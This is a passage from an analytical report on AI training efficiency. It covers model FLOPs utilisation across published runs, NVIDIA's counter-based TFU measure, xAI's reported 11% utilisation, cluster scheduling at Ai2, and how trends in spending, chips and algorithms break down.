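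Reflection's overall goodput was 77%, or about 83% excluding the 1.7 days in which it used the cluster for other purposes. Raising goodput from 83% to Google's 93% would have given 12% more training in the same time, the same gain as raising the average MFU from 18% to about 20%.

### Whether utilisation has risen

The table shows MFU recalculated with the peaks used so far, and with 312 teraFLOP/s for the A100. For models trained in a 16-bit format, the last two columns are the same.

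| Run and year | Type | Chips | Format | Reported figure | MFU on the 16-bit peak | MFU on the peak of the format used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | Dense | V100 | 16-bit | 21.3% MFU | 21% | 21% |
| PaLM, 2022 | Dense | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | 46% MFU | 46% | 46% |
| LLaMA 65B, 2023 | Dense | 2,048 A100 | 16-bit | 380 tokens/s per chip | 48% | 48% |
| MegaScale test, 2024 | Dense | 12,288 A100-generation GPUs | 16-bit | 55.2% MFU | 55% | 55% |
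| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | Dense | 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 400 teraFLOP/s | 40% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | Mixture-of-experts | 2,048 H800 | Mostly FP8 | 2.664 million chip-hours | 35% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | Mixture-of-experts | 32,000, probably H100 | FP8 | 390 teraFLOP/s | 39% | 20% |
| EngGPT2, 2026 | Mixture-of-experts | A100 | 16-bit | 21% average MFU | 21% | 21% |
| Olmo-core test, 2026 | Mixture-of-experts | 512 B300 | MXFP8 | 858 teraFLOP/s | 38% | 19% |
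| Beam, 2026 | Mixture-of-experts | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 21% steady MFU | 21% | 21% |

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) roughly doubled between GPT-3 and PaLM and then stayed between 40% and 55% for dense models. All five mixture-of-experts entries are between 17% and 21% when measured against the hardware's peak throughput for the number format used, which supports Fu's figure of about 20%. However, ByteDance and the BaGuaLu-2 team reported around 30%, so 20% is not a ceiling.

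Measured against the 16-bit peak, utilisation declines much less, and some recent runs almost match Llama 3. If Meta trained Behemoth on H100s, each chip did 390 teraFLOP/s of useful work, compared with 400 for Llama 3, even though Meta had switched to FP8, which has twice the peak. The speed Meta gained from FP8 seems to have roughly offset the extra overhead of a mixture-of-experts model.

Developers changed the type of model, the number format and the chip in the same few years, so ten entries can't separate their effects. Realised throughput per chip has still risen a great deal. LLaMA 65B reached about 150 teraFLOP/s per chip and the Olmo-core test reached 858, although the Olmo-core test had the lower MFU whichever peak is used to calculate it.

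### Lower MFU and the cost of training

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 405B offer the clearest case of lower MFU together with cheaper training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes Llama's performance as comparable or worse, although Meta used about 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's whole project. For the main training stage alone, the saving breaks down as follows:

ratio of chip-hours (11.6) = ratio of training compute (11.1) × ratio of throughput per chip (1.04)

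Nearly all of the saving came from doing fewer operations. DeepSeek activated 37 billion parameters per token, while Llama used all 405 billion. Chip speed made almost no difference, even though DeepSeek's MFU, measured against the peak for the number format it used, was half as high. The comparison favours DeepSeek somewhat, because its total seems to exclude lost time. If its goodput had been 90%, Llama's total would still have been more than 10 times as large.

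The saving also excludes earlier experiments, and some critics doubt DeepSeek's numbers. But the basic result follows from the number of active parameters, not the exact chip-hours. A developer that insisted on a high MFU would have chosen the dense model and paid far more.

Beam shows that low MFU can make training more expensive. By the simple formula, Reflection did about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, almost exactly as much as DeepSeek. It used roughly 2.5 million productive GB300-hours, only 7% fewer chip-hours than DeepSeek, on chips with 2.3 times the BF16 peak. If a GB300 costs at least 1.6 times as much per hour as an H800, in line with the earlier estimate for the GB200 and the H100, each useful operation cost Reflection about 1.5 times as much. Beam may be the better model, since methods improved in the two years between the two runs, but that would be a gain in algorithmic efficiency,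 and higher utilisation would have added to it.

### What developers do not publish

Developers choose which figures to release. OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither MFU nor chip-hours for their leading models, and Google gives the time its chips spent computing but not their speed. ByteDance's reliability paper reports MFU during each run only relative to that run's lowest value, so the mixture-of-experts run, which became 58% faster, could have gone from 12% to 19% MFU or from 25% to 40%.

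It isn't clear whether this selection makes the published figures too high or too low. Engineers who publish a paper about training software have a reason to report their best configuration, which raises the figures. But the closed laboratories gain more from each percentage point of utilisation and can pay more people to work on it, so their MFU could well be higher than Reflection's. They also train on larger clusters and change their models often, which could make it lower. Results from several competent teams therefore aren't enough to determine the MFU of the largest spenders.

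Even a complete report on a final training run can leave out most of the computing. Reflection's main training stage took about 3.2 million GPU-hours, but its reinforcement learning used around 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or about 7 million GPU-hours. Between 80% and 84% of those GPUs were generating answers, which leaves chips idle while data moves from memory. The company gives no MFU for this stage, so its 21% figure covers less than a third of the GPU time in the two stages together.

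The table also leaves out experiments, failed runs and idle clusters. Costello (2025) estimates in *The Yield Rate of Large Training Clusters* that only about 3% of Meta's GPU capacity went into models it released. His method is crude, since he guesses how many GPUs were available and Meta also uses them for other products. Even if his estimate is ten times too low, the runs in the table would account for less than a third of the capacity.

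## Records from whole company fleets

A developer's fleet is all the chips it owns or rents. The final training run, which produces a released model, occupies only some of them for some of the time. The others run experiments, write training data, serve customers or stand idle. The average for the fleet weights each use by its share of chip time and counts idle chips as zero:

fleet MFU = sum over all uses of (share of chip time × MFU)

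Suppose a final run takes 10% of a fleet's chip time at 40% MFU, experiments take 60% at 20%, text generation takes 20% at 10%, and the remaining 10% is idle. The fleet then averages 18%. Raising the final run to 50% MFU would lift that average to 19%, whereas raising the experiments from 20% to 25% would lift it to 21%.

Many AI teams do not know their chips' utilisation and often assume it is higher than it is, according to *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute (Smolaks, 2025).

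### Measuring every job from counters on the chip

To report MFU, a team has to add code that counts the operations its model requires. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters, only about a fifth of the workloads did this, leaving 80% of GPU-hours with no MFU figure. The researchers therefore looked for a measure that needs no help from the people running the jobs, and arrived at tensor FLOP utilisation (TFU), which their paper calls overall FLOP utilisation, or OFU.

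They start from a counter in every recent NVIDIA GPU that records the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are working. If the units do the maximum number of operations in each of those cycles, this share equals operations per cycle divided by peak operations per cycle. However, peak throughput is a rate per second, and it assumes the highest clock speed. A GPU slows its clock to stay within its limits on power and temperature, so the share needs a correction:

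TFU = share of cycles with matrix units active × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

An H100's matrix units run at up to 1,830 megahertz. The chip has 132 processor blocks, each of which can do 4,096 operations per cycle in a 16-bit format, and multiplying these three numbers gives its peak of 989 teraFLOP/s. When Pedersen and colleagues ran one large BF16 multiplication repeatedly, the clock averaged only 1,352 megahertz. Even if the matrix units had never paused, the chip would have reached just 74% of its peak, so a fleet of H100s doing this work could not get close to 100% of peak, whatever its software.

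Calculating TFU requires no information about the model or the number format, but the result is biased upwards for two reasons. First, chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and pad incomplete blocks with zeros, and the counter includes this useless work. The extra work averaged 2–3% for large matrices with convenient dimensions but could exceed 50% for small ones. Second, TFU, like HFU, counts recalculation in the backward pass.

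The second bias can make a high TFU overstate useful work by about a third, as one NVIDIA job shows. The company trained an 8-billion-parameter model for generating images and video on 256 GB200s, and the software reported an MFU of 26% while TFU was 34%. The job recalculated the whole forward pass, and including this repeated work raised the software's figure to 33%. The 26% was correct under the usual definition of MFU, although Pedersen and colleagues treat it as a counting error.

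### How well TFU tracks MFU

The researchers first tested TFU on isolated multiplications, where they knew exactly how many operations each one required. They ran 500 random sizes for each of seven combinations of chip and number format. TFU was usually one or two percentage points too high. After they corrected for padding, at least 95% of the results in every combination were within two points of the true value.

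MFU and TFU matched less closely in real training. Over two weeks in August and September 2025, an internal research group ran 608 training jobs on H100s, using between 8 and 5,888 GPUs each. The averages were almost identical, at 25.1% for MFU and 25.0% for TFU, but the two measures differed widely on some jobs, and their correlation was only 0.53. It rose to 0.78 once the researchers excluded 82 jobs in which the training software had miscounted the operations.

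The worst of these jobs trained a small mixture-of-experts model on 288 GPUs and had a reported MFU of 54.27%, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet. The model compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the software calculated the experts' work as if they had received all 2,048. The correct MFU was 18.45%. TFU was also too high, at 25.58%, but by much less. Another group of jobs used several kinds of layer, but the software counted them all as the same kind and gave a figure of 24.51%, compared with 15.56% from the counters.

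In a long training run on 6,144 GB200s, TFU and MFU differed by less than one point on average, and their correlation across 174 jobs was 0.98. While debugging, engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of FP4, FP8 and BF16 to BF16 alone. Both measures then rose because BF16 has a lower peak speed, but each GPU did about as many operations per second as before. The shorter formats therefore added little speed in this run, although a debugging period is not a fair test of them.

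### What NVIDIA's own clusters achieved

The average MFU of about 20% in NVIDIA's fleet review covers only the one-fifth of workloads that reported it. Teams that measure MFU probably care more about it than teams that don't, and the software sometimes overstated MFU. The true average for training may therefore have been lower.

A later figure also suggests this. The summary at the top of NVIDIA's December 2026 post gives an average TFU of 17.2% for general language-model training, measured over 54.8 million GPU-hours, which is what 75,000 GPUs provide in a month. The best-tuned runs reached 30–40%. These numbers deserve less confidence than those in the paper, because a language model wrote the summary, which carries a warning to verify important information. If the numbers are right, the best runs get about twice as much computation from each chip as the average job does.

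The 608 jobs can also be used to check whether large jobs are the problem. The last column of the table gives the average gap between MFU and TFU in percentage points.

| GPUs per job | Number of jobs | Average MFU | Average gap to TFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 28.7% | 7.5 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 |
| 128 | 48 | 24.3% | 4.5 |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 |
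| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 |
| 736 | 11 | 24.2% | 3.6 |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 |
| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 |

Utilisation does not fall steadily as jobs get larger. It was much higher for the 1,024-GPU jobs than for the 768-GPU jobs, and about the same for the 2,944-GPU jobs as for the 64-GPU jobs. The high average at 288 GPUs comes at least partly from the counting error, and without that group the overall mean drops from 25.1% to 23.3%.

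The table can't isolate the effect of job size, because the jobs trained different models. The nine largest jobs varied by only about 0.1 points, so they were probably restarts of a single run. The 64-GPU jobs filled only eight servers and still reached just 23.6%, with a small gap between the two measures, so the difficulty of coordinating thousands of chips can't explain their low result.

Some causes of low utilisation were trivial. A team training a robotics model on 256 H100s noticed lower TFU than expected and recorded what the software was doing. Someone had left a debugging option on in the team's shared code, so the program was checking every exchange between GPUs through the much slower CPUs. Removing the option raised utilisation by a factor of 2.5. Getting the same gain by adding hardware would have taken another 384 GPUs, costing about $15 million at the $40,000 per installed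 H100 assumed earlier.

NVIDIA's clusters differ from those of a company like OpenAI or Anthropic because they serve many research groups, some working on robots or video, and few of their jobs have as much money at stake as a leading language model. But NVIDIA designs the chips and writes much of the training software, and its clusters still average around 20% utilisation.

### The xAI memo

The best-known utilisation figure for a leading developer's chips comes from xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026. In a memo that spring, Nicolls, xAI's new president, told staff that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors. According to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, Nicolls called the training performance of its computing "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months. The article gives no percentage.

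The percentage comes from The Information, which cited a person who had seen the data in an internal memo and reported that xAI's MFU was around 11% "in recent weeks". The story was published by 1 May, the date of a short third-party summary, *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026).

The Information also reported that xAI had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but did not say that the 11% was an average over all of them. If the 11% is the MFU of jobs while they are running, xAI's training software was very inefficient. If it also counts idle chips, the software could have been quite good, since jobs running at 35% MFU on 31% of the chips would give the same figure. The article's explanation is that researchers use GPUs in bursts and then stop to study the results. This fits the second reading better, because such pauses do not lower the MFU of a running job.

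The utilisation figure also depends on which number format's peak speed it is measured against. If xAI divided by the FP8 peak, its 11% would be 22% of the BF16 peak. The public reports don't settle any of this.

If the 11% does cover all 500,000 GPUs, they did as much work as about 138,000 would have done at 40%, which is a good MFU. Mujtaba's news article *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* made the number sound worse by reporting that xAI was using the equivalent of about 60,000 GPUs. This treats MFU as the share of chips in use, and by the same logic a developer at 40% would be leaving 60% of its chips unused.

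Mujtaba also compared xAI's 11% with 43% at Meta and 46% at Google, but gave no source for the Meta and Google figures. Both match single training runs, Llama 3 405B at its best and PaLM in 2022. If those are the sources, Mujtaba compared xAI's recent average with two carefully prepared runs of dense models, one of them four years old, and the figures don't cover the rest of Meta's or Google's chips.

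There is less evidence for a fair comparison. Smolaks estimates that training servers are in operation 80% of the time and that well-optimised models then reach 35–45% of the chips' peak. Multiplying the two gives 28–36% of peak overall, which is optimistic because many models are not well optimised. xAI's result was a little over half of NVIDIA's internal averages of 17–20%, but only a quarter of Meta's result.

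A researcher at a rival company told The Information that xAI's 11% utilisation was "appallingly low", although most of its competitors found it difficult to get above 40%.

Mujtaba attributes the low utilisation to scale, saying that small clusters are unproblematic but utilisation collapses with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Scale may be part of the reason at xAI, but NVIDIA's 64-GPU jobs show that utilisation can be low without a giant cluster. Mujtaba also describes the fleet as a mixture of H100s and H200s, whereas SemiAnalysis counted about 30,000 newer GB200s at xAI's first large site alone, next to roughly 200,000 of the older chips. New types of chip usually bring new software problems. The fleet's owner now rents some of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

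### Broken, idle and parked chips

Low MFU in running jobs is only one way for a fleet to lose output. Ai2's infrastructure team, which manages several thousand GPUs for about 150 researchers, also tracks occupancy and availability, which is how often the hardware is healthy and ready for work. Multiplying these by the utilisation of the chips that have a job gives the output of the whole fleet:

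fleet utilisation = availability × occupancy × utilisation of assigned chips

For example, a fleet with 95% availability, 90% occupancy and 25% utilisation delivers 21% of its peak. Running similar jobs on every idle chip would raise this to 24%. Raising utilisation to 40% instead would bring it to 34%.

Ai2 adds a measure it calls impact, which is how often the most valuable jobs get the chips. Impact does not fit into the formula, but a cluster can score well on everything else while running experiments of little value.

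The institute's old scheduler did badly on impact. It ranked jobs by priority, and researchers could protect some jobs from interruption. Researchers gained nothing by choosing a low priority, so eventually every running job had the highest one and the ranking became meaningless. The protected jobs also reduced availability. Engineers on call spent most of their support time persuading researchers to stop jobs on machines that needed repair.

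Ai2 then gave important projects their own GPUs. This guaranteed access but lowered occupancy, because a team's GPUs could sit idle while it analysed results and another team waited. The scheduler that Ai2 described in October 2026 instead gives each project a share of GPU time, which managers set in advance based on how valuable they expect the work to be. A project can use its share when it has something to run, and others can use the chips in the meantime.

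Measuring utilisation does not solve these problems if people have a reason to inflate it. Ai2 recounts a story from a 2011 paper about a search company that gave dedicated machines only to users who could guarantee high utilisation, so the users put infinite loops in their code. Something similar may have happened at xAI, where some teams reran finished tests to improve their usage figures, according to *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%*, though that claim is third-hand. TFU would not reveal this practice, because the counters record a repeated calculation the same way as a useful one.

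### How much research computing goes to final runs

Outsiders can rarely see how a company allocates its chips, but they can sometimes estimate what it spends on each use. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how much of three companies' R&D compute spending went to the final training runs of released models. R&D compute covers experiments and all training, but not serving users. The last column multiplies the study's estimates.

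| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |

Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that published their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took the training compute of each released model and converted it to dollars:

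cost = training compute ÷ (peak throughput × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They did not know the MFU or the price, so they calculated the result 50,000 times with different plausible values. For the main stage of training, most MFU values were between 15% and 35%, and most prices between $1.50 and $3.00 per hour. They also matched each period of spending with models released about three months later, because companies pay for computing before release.

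These shares are rough. Halving the assumed MFU would double the estimated cost of the final runs. The assumption for reinforcement learning is especially uncertain, and the study gives 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. MiniMax's share also includes an expensive video model. Without the company's video models, the share would be about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's total covers only computing bought from other companies, so its true share could be smaller than 12.3%.

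Only large errors would change the main finding. Even at MiniMax, the share of spending that went to final runs would have to more than double to reach half.

However, Denain and Wu point out that a dollar spent on experiments tends to buy fewer useful operations than one spent on final runs, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs lower utilisation. If OpenAI's final runs had twice the MFU of its other research, for example, their 9.6% share of the cost paid for about 18% of the operations.

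Anthropic's more recent accounts show that research can also take more compute spending than serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of this, or more than $4.4 billion, went to R&D, and an estimated third or less went to serving customers. In all of 2025, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models, according to Epoch AI, which cites The Information, though this total and the R&D figure may not cover exactly the same things. The filing's split does not separate final runs from experiments.

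At OpenAI in 2024, doubling the MFU of the final runs would have saved 4.8% of R&D compute spending, while making everything else 10% more efficient would have saved 8.2%. A developer that tunes only its largest run therefore leaves most of its R&D compute spending unchanged. Savings outside the final runs may be harder to get, because that work includes thousands of small and changing jobs, and some of it is text generation, which is slow for reasons that better training software cannot fix.

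### When low utilisation is worth the money

The number of operations an experiment performs is a poor guide to how much it teaches. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on research computing other than final training runs. Even if that research had made the final runs free, it would have saved less than $500 million, so it could only pay for itself through better models or through methods that carry over to later and larger runs. A developer in this position may reasonably accept idle chips if researchers get their answers sooner.

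A simple textbook model of a queue shows how quickly waiting times grow as a cluster fills up. If jobs arrive at random, vary randomly in length and run one at a time, then:

average wait = average job length × occupancy ÷ (1 − occupancy)

In a simple model of a cluster that runs one job at a time, the average wait is four times the average job length at 80% occupancy and nine times at 90%. A project of ten two-hour experiments, each depending on the result of the last, would take 100 hours at 80% occupancy and 200 hours at 90%. However, the cluster would complete 11% fewer jobs at the lower occupancy. Lower occupancy is therefore better when each experiment depends on the last result, but worse when researchers can submit all ten at once. Real clusters run many jobs at once, so waits are shorter than in this model, but they rise in the same way as occupancy increases.

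Ai2 does not really have this choice. When researchers ask for two or three times as many GPUs as there are, a job is waiting for every idle chip, and the institute can shorten the queue only by turning work away. It can still keep a few GPUs free for quick access. At Denain and Wu's prices, a server with eight GPUs costs $12–24 an hour, much less than an hour of work by a researcher who can't continue without it. Holding a server with an idle job, as Ai2's researchers did, can be sensible for one person with an urgent bug. If many people do it all day, the institute loses a large part of its cluster.

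Similar arithmetic applies to tuning. A one-day experiment on 256 H100s costs about $12,300 at $2 per GPU-hour. Doubling its MFU would save about $6,100, roughly what a week of an engineer's time costs at $150 an hour. Researchers who will discard the model the following week therefore have little reason to spend a week tuning it, but the same work would save about $120,000 if they plan to run 20 versions.

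Some low utilisation is still wasteful. The debugging option on NVIDIA's robotics cluster made each experiment slower and more expensive without helping the research. Leaving a GPU with a team that has nothing to run doesn't help either, nor does repeating a finished test to look busy. Faults in shared code are particularly worth finding because they affect many jobs at once. At OpenAI's 2024 level of spending, cutting the cost of all research outside the final runs by 1% would have saved about $45 million.

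## Trend studies of spending, chips and algorithms

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts growth in the training compute of leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. A 10% gain in research efficiency can save a developer a lot of money, but it is small compared with that growth. Trend studies try to work out how much of the growth came from spending, better chips, longer runs and higher utilisation, and what better algorithms contributed beyond it.

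Estimates from 2024 put growth in the compute used to train large AI models at about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's newer estimate has a 90% range of four- to sixfold a year, but it mostly describes older models, because developers have disclosed little about their largest closed models since early 2025. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

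### Capital expenditure in 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, a record and 84% more than a year earlier. The table shows each company's expected spending for the whole year. It also gives free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure. The free cash flow figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the companies' results.

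| Company | 2026 spending, as expected in January | 2026 spending, as expected in October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

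Alphabet and Meta expected to spend about twice as much as in 2025. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta invested more cash than their businesses generated in the quarter, so money may be starting to limit them. However, a $5.2 billion EU fine and a growing stock of TPUs also reduced Alphabet's cash flow. Microsoft still had cash to spare and was limited more by access to hardware than by its budget. It had planned to spend about $50 billion in the quarter but spent $45.2 billion, because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late.

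This spending continues a longer trend. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses regulatory filings to add up the spending of the four companies in the table and Oracle. Their combined spending has grown by 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and would reach $770 billion in 2026 if it kept growing at that rate. The four companies expected to spend $720–740 billion that year, not counting Oracle.

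Capital expenditure is a poor measure of spending on training, because it also covers chips used to serve customers, choose advertisements or run other companies' software. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly fourfold growth a year. The world's total tripled in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

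Some of this growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't go on indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute, grow a third faster than the total, and reach about 80% within five years. Once their share can't grow any further, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry more than doubles its capital expenditure every year.

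### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI estimates that the peak performance buyers got per dollar, adjusted for inflation, rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% range of 36–66%. It grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. By the end of 2025, NVIDIA's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much peak performance per dollar as the H100.

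These figures are further evidence against the 2018 peak that Dettmers described. They are based on the peak speeds on chip makers' data sheets and leave out the cost of servers and networks, so buyers may not have got the full gain in practice.

Multiplying the growth in price-performance (1.49-fold) by the growth in capital expenditure (1.7-fold) gives about 2.5, which matches Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 57% of this growth and better price-performance for 43%.

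### Utilisation's share of past growth

The same method works for training runs. Writing the number of chips as their value times the performance that a dollar buys gives:

training compute = value of the chips × peak performance per dollar × length of the run × MFU

When factors multiply, their growth rates multiply too, so the logarithms of the growth rates add up:

ln(growth in training compute) = ln(growth in chip value) + ln(growth in performance per dollar) + ln(growth in run length) + ln(growth in MFU)

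Dividing each term by the total gives that factor's share of the growth.

Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. This cost depends on the value of the chips and how long the run occupies them. Runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which leaves 2.5-fold growth in the value of the chips. Epoch AI has no trend for utilisation, so the calculation assigns it whatever the other factors leave unexplained:

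growth in MFU = 5 ÷ (2.5 × 1.49 × 1.4) ≈ 0.96

| Factor | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the chips | 2.5× | 0.92 | 57% |
| Length of the run | 1.4× | 0.34 | 21% |
| Peak performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.40 | 25% |
| MFU (remainder) | 0.96× | −0.04 | −3% |
| Training compute | 5× | 1.61 | 100% |

More chips and longer runs together explain 78% of the growth, and better chips another 25%. Utilisation seems to have fallen slightly.

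The calculation assumes that the 3.5-fold growth in cost already includes the longer runs. Otherwise, MFU would have had to fall by almost a third every year, from GPT-3's 21% in 2020 to about 3% in 2025, which published runs rule out.

The remainder is too uncertain to show whether utilisation rose or fell. If training compute grew fourfold a year and performance per dollar grew at the top of its range, MFU fell by 31% a year. If compute grew sixfold and performance per dollar grew at the bottom of its range, MFU rose by 26% a year. The data also cover different periods, since the price data start in 2023 and the compute data in 2020.

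Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so a chip gets about the same score in FP8 as in BF16. The matching measure of utilisation is therefore model FLOP utilisation (MFU) relative to the chip's 16-bit peak. In published training runs, MFU rose from 21% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 40% for Llama 3 in 2024, or 17% a year. That would account for about 10% of the growth in training compute. But MFU fell from 46% for PaLM in 2022 to about 39% for Llama 4 Behemoth in 2025.

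Utilisation contributed little by either comparison. Even raising it from 21% to 100% would have increased training compute less than fivefold, while the total increase was 10,000-fold.

Improving utilisation could still be a good investment, even though it contributed only a small share of past growth. Developers may have neglected it because buying chips was easier, in which case easy gains could remain. However, doubling MFU would equal only about five months of growth at the current rate.

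Longer training runs will also soon stop helping. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. To maintain 5-fold growth, developers would have to increase the value of their chips 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

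### Where algorithmic gains came from

Researchers have usually described algorithmic efficiency as improving at a steady yearly rate. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach the same performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of 2.8 a year.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions that account for this number. They began with ablations, experiments that change one part of a model or its training and measure how much compute it then needs to reach the same loss. The parts included the activation function (a simple operation between matrix products), how the model represents word order, and the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters). Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

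The improvements also overlapped. Together with the switch to transformers from LSTMs, a leading earlier design for language models, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, but multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Including outside estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, the total gain was still less than 100-fold at this small scale.

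To see whether the gains grow with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes and fitted a curve relating loss to training compute C:

loss − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the prediction error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A larger α means loss falls faster as compute grows. The value of α was 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with older components and 0.067 for an LSTM.

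The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the newer components save a similar percentage of compute at any scale. The LSTM falls further behind as training gets larger. Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's advantage:

advantage over the LSTM ∝ C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and calculated a total gain of 3,360-fold.

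| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| From the Kaplan to the Chinchilla scaling rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |

Developers use scaling rules to divide compute between a larger model and more text. The Kaplan rule of 2020 put most of any extra compute into a larger model, while the Chinchilla rule of 2022 increased model size and the amount of text in equal proportion. Like the switch to transformers, the switch from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule saves more compute in larger runs.

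Much of what looks like a stream of new inventions may therefore be the effect of using two inventions with ever-larger budgets. If a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with 4.1 times as much compute each time, the model's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year without any new ideas, while its advantage over a dense transformer stays at twofold. Measured against the dense transformer, there is no algorithmic progress.

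### How well the finding holds up

The result relies on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100s. The LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the curve has to be extended by about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 budgets. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. However, the two main changes explained most of the gain in every variant they tried.

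Epoch AI published a response by a researcher who had contributed to some of the earlier estimates of yearly gains. He accepts that scale explains part of the measured progress, but calls the extrapolation heroic and does not want to rely too much on one paper. His best guess is that software, meaning algorithms and data together, becomes about ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. The estimates he collected are even more uncertain, with error ranges from a factor of about 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year.

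A tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. According to the response, this is hard to explain by changes in model design alone, and better training data is the other likely cause. Beren Millidge also argues for the importance of data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He describes 2022–2024 as largely a period of scaling up models and data, but sees signs that algorithmic advances, including reinforcement learning and new forms of attention, have begun to contribute more since then.

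Some of the gain from data also depends on earlier computing. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But such figures usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so part of the apparent gain comes from compute the developer has already used.

Estimates that agree can also mislead if they measure different things, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues of three that all imply roughly three- to fourfold yearly gains. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware leaves about a threefold yearly gain, but this is in the cost of running a model rather than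 training it.

### When algorithmic progress depends on compute

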